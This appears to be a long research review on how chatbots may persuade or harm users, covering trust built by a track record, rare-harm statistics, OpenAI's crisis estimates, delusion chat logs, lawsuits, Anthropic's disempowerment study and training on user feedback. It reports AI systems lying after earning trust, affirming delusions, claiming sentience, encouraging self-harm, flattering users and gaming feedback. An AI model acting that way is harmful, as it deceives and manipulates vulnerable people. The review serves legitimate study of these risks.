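The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people should think of a persuasive AI as an adviser who is usually worth believing, rather than as the salesman they tend to imagine. In the post's example, a politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later, the same AI falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. Believing it seems sensible, because the AI has been right so often and rivals who check everything will fall behind.

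A simple model shows why a good record could matter so much. Suppose the politician thinks there is a 10% chance that the adviser is disloyal, which is odds of 1 to 9. She judges the AI by its record, using a standard rule which says that after n correct claims out of n, the chance that the next one is correct is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If she considers the AI equally reliable whether the adviser is loyal or not, the accusation multiplies the odds by n + 1:

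odds of disloyalty after the accusation = (1 ÷ 9) × (n + 1)

An accusation from a stranger (n = 0) leaves her at 10%. The same accusation would take her to 40% after five correct claims and to 92% after a hundred.

This reasoning treats the earlier claims as a fair sample, but an AI that is honest until it has something to gain by lying would have the same record. Suppose the politician thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI would make this accusation whether or not it was true. The accusation can then multiply the odds that it is true by at most ten, so her belief can't rise above 53%, however long the record. Months of good advice are strong evidence that an adviser is competent, but much weaker evidence about its aims.

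The post also considers the objection that somebody would expose the lie. It replies that the AI may decide what the politician reads, and that she may treat a contradiction from a second AI as an ordinary mistake. These scenarios are plausible, but the post has no data on how people behave in them.

### How people respond to a record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, directly tested the effect of an AI's track record. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 puzzles, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. For the first four, the AI argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, and the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth was a puzzle the student was unsure about, and the AI always argued against the student's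 answer.

| AI's record on the first four puzzles | Students who accepted its answer on the fifth | Average shift in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 48 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 30 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 19 |

The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. An AI with a perfect record was just as successful when it gave a false fifth answer, persuading 96% of the 24 students who received one. In a later experiment, a good record also helped AI advisers more than human ones.

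These results support the argument that a track record increases influence, but the AI also influenced people without one. On the first puzzle, before the AI had any record, 56% of students in the "always wrong" group gave up a correct answer when the AI disagreed with them. The students had been very confident in those answers, though the figure comes from fewer than 40 people. Jones and colleagues conclude from the four experiments that people's reliance on the AI started high and fell when they saw errors, rather than growing with good advice.

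People adjusted to how helpful an assistant was only when someone told them the correct answers. With this feedback, helpful assistants persuaded people 67% of the time overall, and unhelpful ones 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers describe the two as equally persuasive. Outside the laboratory, a programmer finds out quickly whether code runs, but someone who follows advice about a pension may wait decades to learn whether it was good. Users could come to trust a chatbot because of answers they can check, and then rely on it for advice like this.

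Even people who notice an AI's errors may not realize that it is deceiving them. Students whose AI got all of the first four puzzles wrong rated an honest mistake and deliberate deception as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, although the AI had been following instructions to mislead them. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, 17.5% of reactions to an invented fact expressed distrust, 20.1% expressed acceptance that AI can make mistakes, and another 20.1% made trust conditional on the chatbot's future performance. Someone who takes a lie for a mistake may keep trusting the chatbot about everything else.

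If real users notice errors, one-session studies will overstate the influence of a chatbot that often makes them. They may understate the influence of an accurate one, though perhaps not by much, since people rely on chatbots heavily from the start. But the track record in Jones and colleagues' study consisted of four chats of about a minute each, on puzzles with nothing at stake. A politician deciding whether to sack a friend would presumably be much more sceptical of a stranger's advice, so months of good advice could make more of a difference.

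## Average effects and harm concentrated in a few users

Attachment and trust build up much more in some users than in others, so the effects of long use are probably uneven. An average treatment effect can't show this. Suppose a chatbot moves 1% of people by 50 points and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 points, the same as if it moved everyone by half a point. A half-point shift is harmless on most subjects, but a 50-point shift could mean that someone has become convinced her family is plotting against her.

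Most experiments would miss both. The largest recent ones have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point average effect. Adjusting for opening ratings would reduce that number.

Researchers can detect large effects on a few users with a smaller sample by counting large changes. Suppose 1% of the control group move by 40 points or more because they answered carelessly or changed their minds. In the chat group, about 2% will. Detecting that difference takes roughly 2,300 people per group, a seventeenth of the sample needed to detect the difference in averages. Researchers still couldn't tell which of the people with large changes the chatbot had influenced, since about half of them would have moved that much without it.

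### What a study with no cases can rule out

Some harms are too serious to average at all, such as a psychotic episode. For these, researchers would want to know how often they happen, and a study will often find none. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

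If researchers check 10,000 people and find no cases of harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 0.03% (statisticians call this the rule of three). Among ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, that would be 270,000 people. The study gives no reason to think the chatbot harms that many, but it can't rule it out.

In the Google DeepMind study, about 6,700 people talked to the AI. If the researchers had looked for severe reactions among them and found none, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such reactions would be 0.045%, or about 400,000 weekly users. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1,000 weekly users are affected, a study would need to find no cases among 2.7 million participants.

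These limits apply to a single conversation. Suppose each conversation carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm. A one-session study of 10,000 people would have only about a 10% chance of including a case. But someone who has 100 conversations a year would face a yearly risk of about 0.1%, so about 900,000 out of 900 million such users would be seriously harmed each year.

The rule also assumes that the participants resemble the users and that the researchers would recognise the harm if it happened. A questionnaire about planning law, answered two minutes after the chat, would not detect the start of a delusion.

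### Who is missing from short studies

Some researchers exclude people with a history of psychosis or recent suicidal thoughts to protect them, but this removes some of the people most likely to have a severe reaction. Requiring consent removes others, because people who think they are being watched are unlikely to join a study that records their conversations. Suppose 1% of users are susceptible, but they are a fifth as likely as others to volunteer and a fifth as likely to pass the screening. A study of 10,000 people would then include about 4 of them instead of 100.

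Those four would probably discuss a safe topic for a few minutes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how different a harmful history can be. It analyses logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, with 391,562 messages (about 20,600 per person) across 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was about 82, so a few were extremely long.

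### What subgroup analyses can show

A subgroup analysis compares the effect on one kind of participant, such as lonely people, with the effect on everyone else. The difference between the two effects is called an interaction, and detecting one takes a much larger sample than detecting an overall effect of the same size. If the subgroup is a share q of the participants, the sample has to be larger by a factor of:

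1 ÷ [q × (1 − q)]

The factor is 4 for two equal halves and about 100 for a subgroup of 1%. The table shows the sample needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the subgroup and the rest, again with a standard deviation of 25. Detecting an overall effect of 10 points would take only about 200 people.

| Subgroup's share of participants | Total sample | People in the subgroup |
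|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 | 400 |
| 10% | 2,200 | 220 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 200 |
| 0.07% | 280,000 | 200 |

Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many people in every row. Researchers need far fewer people if they recruit the rare group on purpose. For example, 400 lonely people and 400 others would be enough to detect a 10-point difference. That works for loneliness, but exposing 400 people in a suicidal crisis to a manipulative chatbot would be indefensible.

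A subgroup analysis can also make a tail easier to find. Suppose everyone in the 1% who move by 50 points belongs to a tenth of the participants whom the researchers can identify in advance. That tenth moves by 5 points on average, and detecting the difference takes about 8,700 people, compared with 78,000 in total for the half-point average. But the researchers have to measure the right trait. If the susceptible people are no more common among the lonely than among others, splitting even a very large sample by loneliness won't reveal them. Testing many traits doesn't solve the problem either, because 20 independent tests of traits that make no difference have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result.

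A finding that vulnerable participants responded much like everyone else is weak evidence unless the study included hundreds of them. The problem would be worse for systems that learn from feedback to treat susceptible users differently, since volunteers might never see that behaviour.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

Companies that run chatbots can look for rare cases among all their users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for people who use ChatGPT in a given week. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users that its chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed in the same month.

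| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

At these rates, a perfectly representative study of 10,000 users would include about 7 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 15 with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Even a very large effect on them would barely change the average.

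Some users show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. OpenAI warns that a system searching for something this rare will flag some people wrongly. Suppose 500 of a million users are in a psychotic or manic crisis. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others will flag about 950 people, more than half of them by mistake. OpenAI hasn't given the error rates needed to correct for this. The detector will also miss people who never mention their symptoms.

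A weekly figure alone isn't enough to work out how many people are affected in a year. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis every week, the yearly total would be 560,000, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million.

Most importantly, these figures measure how common distress is among users, not how much of it ChatGPT causes. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes the 560,000 as people turning to the chatbot for mental health help, but the estimate doesn't show that either. To measure the harm, we would need to know how many users would have had the same symptoms without the chatbot. OpenAI's estimate would be the same whether ChatGPT caused a net 10,000 cases, because 550,000 users would have had symptoms without it, or prevented a net 10,000, because 570,000 would have.

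OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. An automated evaluation rated 92% of responses from the updated GPT-5 as complying with OpenAI's guidelines, compared with 27% for the version released in August 2025. We can't multiply the remaining 8% by 560,000 to estimate how many people get a bad response, because OpenAI chose conversations on which models were likely to fail. But the improvement shows how quickly a model's behaviour towards people in crisis can change.

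### Chat logs from people with delusions

Moore and colleagues studied individual cases. They found their 19 participants through a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them and through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Journalists had already reported on some of the participants. The researchers used a language model to label each message for 28 features, such as delusional thinking or a claim by the chatbot to be sentient. On a test sample of 560, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time.

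The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Nine users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot told the user that their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% it misrepresented itself as sentient. One user started out writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. Another died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

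The researchers checked by hand every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent messages. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% and one-third of cases.

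Some of the patterns look like mutual escalation. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages. But someone already absorbed in a chatbot is more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep talking, so this doesn't prove that romance prolonged the conversations.

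Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, and they had no comparison group of ordinary users. The chatbot might flatter everyone as much as it flattered the 19 people in the study, most of whom may have used the same model, GPT-4o. In that case, flattery alone couldn't explain why these people developed delusions and others didn't, although it could still be dangerous for people who are prone to them. Analyses of large numbers of ordinary conversations could provide a comparison.

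Clinical reports have a similar limit. Moore and colleagues cite two. Olsen and colleagues reviewed psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, and Pierre and colleagues studied one person in detail. Neither team analysed the patients' conversations. Together with the logs, these cases are good evidence that chatbots sometimes affirm and extend delusions over many weeks, which could not have been seen in a ten-minute experiment. They don't show how often this happens, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

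### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Court cases could eventually produce more evidence, but so far they consist mostly of allegations. Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed that August, his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that he broke its terms of service, that he told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts had begun at age 11, and that the complaint quotes selectively from his chats. OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The logs are sealed, so outsiders can't check which account describes them more accurately.

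The case has not reached trial. In early 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the court to handle it together with other suits. There are 13 suits in all according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and 12 according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In the latest reported step, another judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

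In a related case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him and trying to kill him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed the suit to continue alongside a separate suit on behalf of the mother's estate, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The complaint itself describes a delusional world that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe". That would fit an effect that is severe in a few predisposed people and absent in most others.

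More suits followed in October 2026. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes one on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The plaintiffs say he had no history of mental illness. Two other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT manipulated them into psychosis over several months. The plaintiff in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* already had bipolar disorder. If both accounts are accurate, excluding people with a diagnosis from a study would remove some of those at risk, but not all.

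*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes lawsuits that eight US states filed against OpenAI in the same week. The states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and build dependency. A court could find that the safety claims were misleading without establishing how many people ChatGPT harmed.

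We can't estimate the rate of harm from the number of lawsuits. Plaintiffs have to prove their claims, and lawyers choose the cases they think they can win. But many people who were harmed will never sue, and some families won't know that a chatbot was involved.

### The case against blaming the chatbot

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have some who become psychotic while using it, even if it has no effect on them. If one person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, that is 90,000 people among 900 million users. Many would talk to the chatbot about their delusions, and some would leave logs much like those Moore and colleagues collected. Journalists and support groups would hear about the most dramatic cases, but nobody would report the user who calmed down after the chatbot disagreed that she was being followed.

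The content of a delusion doesn't show whether a chatbot caused it, either. People have long built delusions around new technology. Moore and colleagues point to a classic 1919 paper on patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Someone who believes that ChatGPT is conscious might have had delusions about radio or satellites in another decade. But unlike a radio, a chatbot can respond to each new idea by agreeing with it and adding details, so this history doesn't show that chatbots are harmless.

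Some vulnerable users may also benefit. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had fewer symptoms after using a chatbot built for therapy than people on a waiting list. The trial is better causal evidence than any of the case reports, but it tested a different product. People on a waiting list also receive no attention, so part of the benefit might have come from getting any kind of help. If a general chatbot helped some users and harmed others, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

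A company could measure the net effect of a safeguard by giving it to a random half of a group of users first. Detecting a 10% fall in a weekly rate of 0.07% would take about 2.1 million users in each half. Together, the two halves would be far larger than any academic trial but only about half a percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025. The company would also have to measure something outside the chat, such as hospital admissions among users who agreed to share their records, because a chatbot that changed the subject would reduce the visible signs of crisis without making anyone better.

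## Conversation logs and platform data

A company that runs a chatbot has records of far more conversations than researchers could afford to collect in an experiment. Users came to the chatbot for their own reasons, and their own money, health and relationships were at stake. Researchers can use these logs to follow one user for months and to find events that occur only once in several thousand conversations.

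But logs lack a control group, a measure of what users believed before and after, and any record of what happens outside the chat. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues are spying on him, the chatbot agrees, and he resigns the next day. We can't tell from the log whether he had already decided to resign, or what he would have done if the chatbot had disagreed. Unless he comes back and mentions it, we won't know that he resigned. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on studying AI use over time, says that logs match ordinary life much better than experiments do but weren't designed to identify causes.

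### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The largest log study closely related to manipulation comes mainly from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely contains enough information to establish any of these, so the researchers rated "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation could lead to disempowerment.

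Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of potential. In one severe example from its instructions, a user plans to invest his life savings because he thinks the phases of the moon predict the price of Bitcoin, and the AI tells him he may have a real edge. Opus also wrote summaries, and software grouped similar ones, so the researchers could read about common patterns without reading anyone's conversation.

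Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates:

| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

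The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

When beliefs were at risk, the AI had usually agreed too readily with what the user already thought and rarely made things up. Most of these conversations escalated, with the user building on each confirmation. In the other two categories, users kept asking for verdicts ("am I wrong?") or for messages to send, and seldom pushed back. Anthropic concludes that users are voluntarily giving up their judgement rather than being passively manipulated.

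That seems a fair description of the transcripts, but people who ask for agreement can still be affected by it. Experiments that measure only movement towards a new position would mostly miss those effects.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the AI and then regretted it, writing, for example, "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because many people who act on bad advice never come back to report it. That is plausible, but they checked this part of the classifier against only a handful of real examples, and some users may have held their false beliefs before they used the AI.

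All these rates are per conversation. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Those could involve 76,000 people once each or a much smaller group who come back several times a day. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which, because they examined each conversation in isolation.

### How classifier errors affect rare events

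The false flags that complicate OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis can also inflate the measured rate of a rare pattern. Suppose a pattern occurs in 1 of 1,300 conversations, and a classifier catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. In 1.3 million conversations:

- 1,000 contain the pattern, and the classifier flags 900 of them.
- 1,299,000 don't contain it, and the classifier flags 1,299 of them.

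Only 900 of the 2,199 flags, or 41%, are correct. The researchers would report a rate of 1 in 591, more than twice the true rate.

These error rates are invented. The Claude classifier must make fewer false flags than this for severe distortion of beliefs, because it flagged only 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.077%) in total. If researchers know the error rates, they can correct the result:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (share of cases caught − false-flag rate)

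The table applies this to a flagged share of 1 in 1,300, assuming that the classifier catches 90% of cases.

| False-flag rate | True rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,170 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,345 | 87% |
| 0.05% | 1 in 3,340 | 35% |

Researchers would have to test the classifier on tens of thousands of harmless conversations to tell the last two rows apart. Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's ratings with one person's ratings of 50 conversations, chosen to include many severe ones. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. One-level errors matter because, for beliefs, moderate cases were about five times as common as severe ones. If Opus rated 10% of truly moderate conversations as severe, the severe total would rise by about half. The first filter would lower the total, since it removed about 12% of conversations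 with moderate or severe potential in a separate test.

The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise. They could estimate the share of correct flags to within about 7 percentage points by reading 200 randomly chosen flagged conversations. Anthropic's privacy rules prevented human review of the main sample, but staff could check the conversations that users share in full with the company when they press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

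Human readers are also an imperfect standard. In the study of 19 people with delusions, Moore and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with the researchers was 0.57, and the researchers' agreement with one another was 0.61.

### Rising rates and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, roughly when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued gradually for months, and the researchers don't attribute it to the models.

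A change in who rates conversations could produce the same trend. Suppose 1,000 people each rate a conversation in one month, and 40 of those conversations are flagged. If a better model then makes fewer mistakes and 300 complaints disappear, the same 40 flagged conversations will make up 5.7% of those rated instead of 4%. Users also discussed more high-risk topics over the year, but this can't explain the whole rise because rates increased within those topics too. A drop in complaints could also have raised the rate within each topic.

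Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of potential. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their values, but stayed above average when someone seemed to have adopted a false belief. The drop is partly a result of the method, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret, among other signs. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. People who don't know that a belief is false have no reason to complain, so a company that relied on user ratings to detect this harm would probably miss it.

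These ratings don't establish that people prefer a disempowering reply to a better one, because nobody saw both. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and MIT connected conversations to individual users and surveyed some of them, which the Claude study couldn't do. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name.

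The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They also surveyed users and linked the 4,076 replies to the respondents' accounts. Power users' conversations contained more emotional cues, and some cues were more than twice as common. Yet the two groups gave similar survey answers, and only a minority in either considered ChatGPT a friend. Those who did had more emotional conversations.

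Even among about 6,000 English-speaking power users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Nearly all the emotional use came from the top tenth, and a few people had a given cue in more than half of their conversations. This supports studying extreme users separately, although heavy emotional use isn't necessarily harmful.

Phang and colleagues followed power users for up to three months. The share of conversations with emotional cues stayed level or fell for most of them, but rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused the changes. Their selection method may also have hidden some growth in emotional cues. Users entered the study after a day of unusually heavy use, and if such days are also more emotional, users' conversations would tend to become less emotional afterwards even if the chatbot had no effect.

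One comparison in the paper shows how badly logs can mislead about whether talking aloud makes people more emotional. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the four-week ChatGPT trial described earlier, which assigned voice or text at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice increased emotional cues. The text version produced more of them than either voice version. The difference in the logs probably arises because people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it by voice.

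### Logs that outside researchers can collect

Researchers without a company's help can use public collections or ask people for their own chat records. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) uses WildChat, which contains one million ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them between April 2023 and May 2024. The models in it are now old, and people who know that strangers will read their conversations may be less likely to mention a crisis.

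Donated histories are more personal. People in the EU have a legal right to a copy of their data. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users obtained their ChatGPT histories, donated them and answered a survey. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) uses the same collection to study what ChatGPT stores in its memory about people. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes a larger set of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, going back to each person's first use of ChatGPT.

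Some of these projects also include evidence about users' lives outside the chat. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), 212 Indian participants donated their Google and YouTube histories as well. The study was about privacy, but the same data could show whether someone looked for a second opinion after a chatbot gave medical advice. In Moore and colleagues' study, journalists had independently confirmed the real-world events described in some people's logs.

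People who donate chat logs choose which ones to share, and many of those logs may be unusable. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI but kept only 145 after excluding very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

Company records can avoid some of this selection. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses Microsoft's logs of Bing Copilot from January to September 2024 and tries to follow people from their first conversation. The logs don't directly show when someone first used the chatbot, so the study excludes anyone who used it in the first three months of the data. The remaining histories can show how people's use changes over time, but there is still no control group.

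### Designs that could establish cause

A company can create the missing control group by giving different versions of its product to different users. One way is to release a new model in some countries before others. Suppose the rate of flagged conversations rises from 40 to 60 per 10,000 where people get the new model in March, and from 38 to 50 where they have to wait until May. The estimated effect by May is:

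(60 − 40) − (50 − 38) = 8 per 10,000

The other 12 would have happened anyway if the early countries would otherwise have followed the same trend as the late ones. That assumption fails if, for example, the company starts with the countries where personal use is growing fastest. It is much safer if the company chooses the order at random. The Claude ratings have no late group to subtract, which is one reason we can't attribute their trend to a new model.

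A randomised product test, like the safeguard trial suggested earlier, is simpler and could compare the current version with one that agrees less readily. Detecting a 20% rise from a rate of 1 in 1,300 would take about 560,000 conversations per group with a perfect classifier, and about 1.4 million per group with the hypothetical classifier described earlier. Both figures assume that conversations are independent. One troubled user may account for many conversations, so a real test would need more.

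Classifier errors usually matter less when comparing an old and a new version of a system than when estimating how common a behavior is, because false flags that are equally frequent for both versions mostly cancel out. They don't cancel if the new version writes in a style that the classifier misreads, so people who don't know which version they are reading should check a sample from each.

A company can extend the test by keeping a random 1% of users, called a holdout group, on the old version for several months after everyone else moves to the new one. It can then measure effects that build up too slowly for a two-week test to detect. With a holdout, OpenAI could have measured the effects of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users. But holdout users may leave for a rival app if their version falls behind, and the company needs a rule for ending the test early if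 either version turns out to be dangerous.

None of these designs measures users' beliefs. If people argue less with one version, it could have persuaded them or stopped giving bad advice. The company would need to survey a random sample from each group about specific beliefs, ideally before and after, and follow up with people who stopped using the product.

The need for consent limits what a company should test on its users. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about any experiment on emotional well-being and opt in, which is partly why they recruited paid volunteers instead of experimenting on ordinary accounts. Opting in brings back some of the problems of laboratory studies, because participants choose to take part and know they are being studied. Testing an extra safeguard raises fewer objections than testing a more manipulative chatbot, since the control group gets the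 product it would have had anyway.

### Who has access in 2026

Only the company can decide which model each user gets, so outsiders can't run most of these tests, but they can randomise settings that users control. A team could recruit people willing to donate their chat histories, ask a random half to switch off the chatbot's memory for a month, and compare the two groups' conversations and survey answers.

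Anthropic and OpenAI have published their classifiers' instructions, so other researchers can apply the same definitions to different chatbots. The companies' two studies report totals and summaries but not the underlying conversations, so outsiders can't recheck the labels and have to trust each company's account of its own product. Neither study includes a randomised test on ordinary users.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives independent researchers a legal right to data from very large online platforms and search engines. Ohme and Seiling (2026) explain in *Finally, Access* that one route covers public data and another lets vetted researchers request non-public records for work on "systemic risks". According to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026), the second route took effect on 29 October 2025, and the risks that researchers can study include effects on mental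 health. National regulators began assessing the first applications in February 2026, according to Brandstätter's *EU’s platform data-access system enters crucial test phase* (2026).

This right applies only to services the EU has designated as very large, meaning they reach at least 45 million people there. Chatbots don't fit neatly into the law's categories. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between Search and Platform* that ChatGPT should count as both a search engine and a platform, because it performs searches and stores what users provide. A summary of *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* describes chatbots as a blind spot in how regulators apply the law and says the paper recommends extending the law to language models.

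Even with access to a designated chatbot's stored conversations, researchers would still lack a control group. They would learn more about cause and effect from the results of randomised tests the company had already run, along with a record of which users got which version. Their access to this data depends partly on how broadly regulators read the law. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026) argue for a broad reading in *Seeing in the dark*.

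## Systems trained on user feedback over long periods

Nearly all the experiments described so far tested a model that stayed the same while people reacted to it. But developers of commercial chatbots collect ratings and usage data, may train the next version on this data, and then release that version to the same users. Over many rounds, users' reactions can shape the model that is influencing them.

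### How training can reward influence

Developers often use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. When the score comes from users, the process has four steps:

1. The model writes replies to a large number of users.
2. Each reply gets a score, such as a thumbs-up, the number of minutes the user stayed, or whether they came back the next day.
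3. The developer adjusts the model so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones become less likely.
4. The new version talks to users, and the process starts again.

The third step uses only the score. If a reply scores well because it made a lonely user feel guilty about leaving, training will make similar replies more common, just as it would for a helpful answer. For this to happen, the model only has to produce such a reply by chance a few times. In the companion-app experiments, for example, a chatbot could keep people talking after they said goodbye by mentioning that it had one more thing to say. A company that trained its model to maximise minutes of use would reward that trick, even if none of its staff had thought of it.

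*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes feedback gaming, where a model gets good ratings for bad replies, from tampering. It reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the user, such as a change in what the user wants.

Feedback gaming can happen within a single conversation. People may approve of a bad reply because the harm comes later, because they like being agreed with, or because they can't see what the system did. The reward from tampering usually comes later, so tampering depends more on the optimisation horizon, the amount of future interaction over which training adds up a system's reward.

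### A toy case of flattery

Suppose a chatbot can either give plain answers or flatter the user, and users rate each session from 0 to 1. They always rate plain answers 0.7. They rate flattery 0.6 for the first three sessions, because they find it a little false, but 0.8 from then on as they come to rely on it.

| Number of sessions | Total for plain answers | Total for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
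| 3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 14.0 | 15.4 |

The total ratings are equal after six sessions, and flattery has the higher total from the seventh. A system trained to maximise the rating of one session would learn to give plain answers, while one trained to maximise the total over twenty sessions would learn to flatter. A one-session experiment would show that users prefer plain answers, but not why a company's training might favour flattery.

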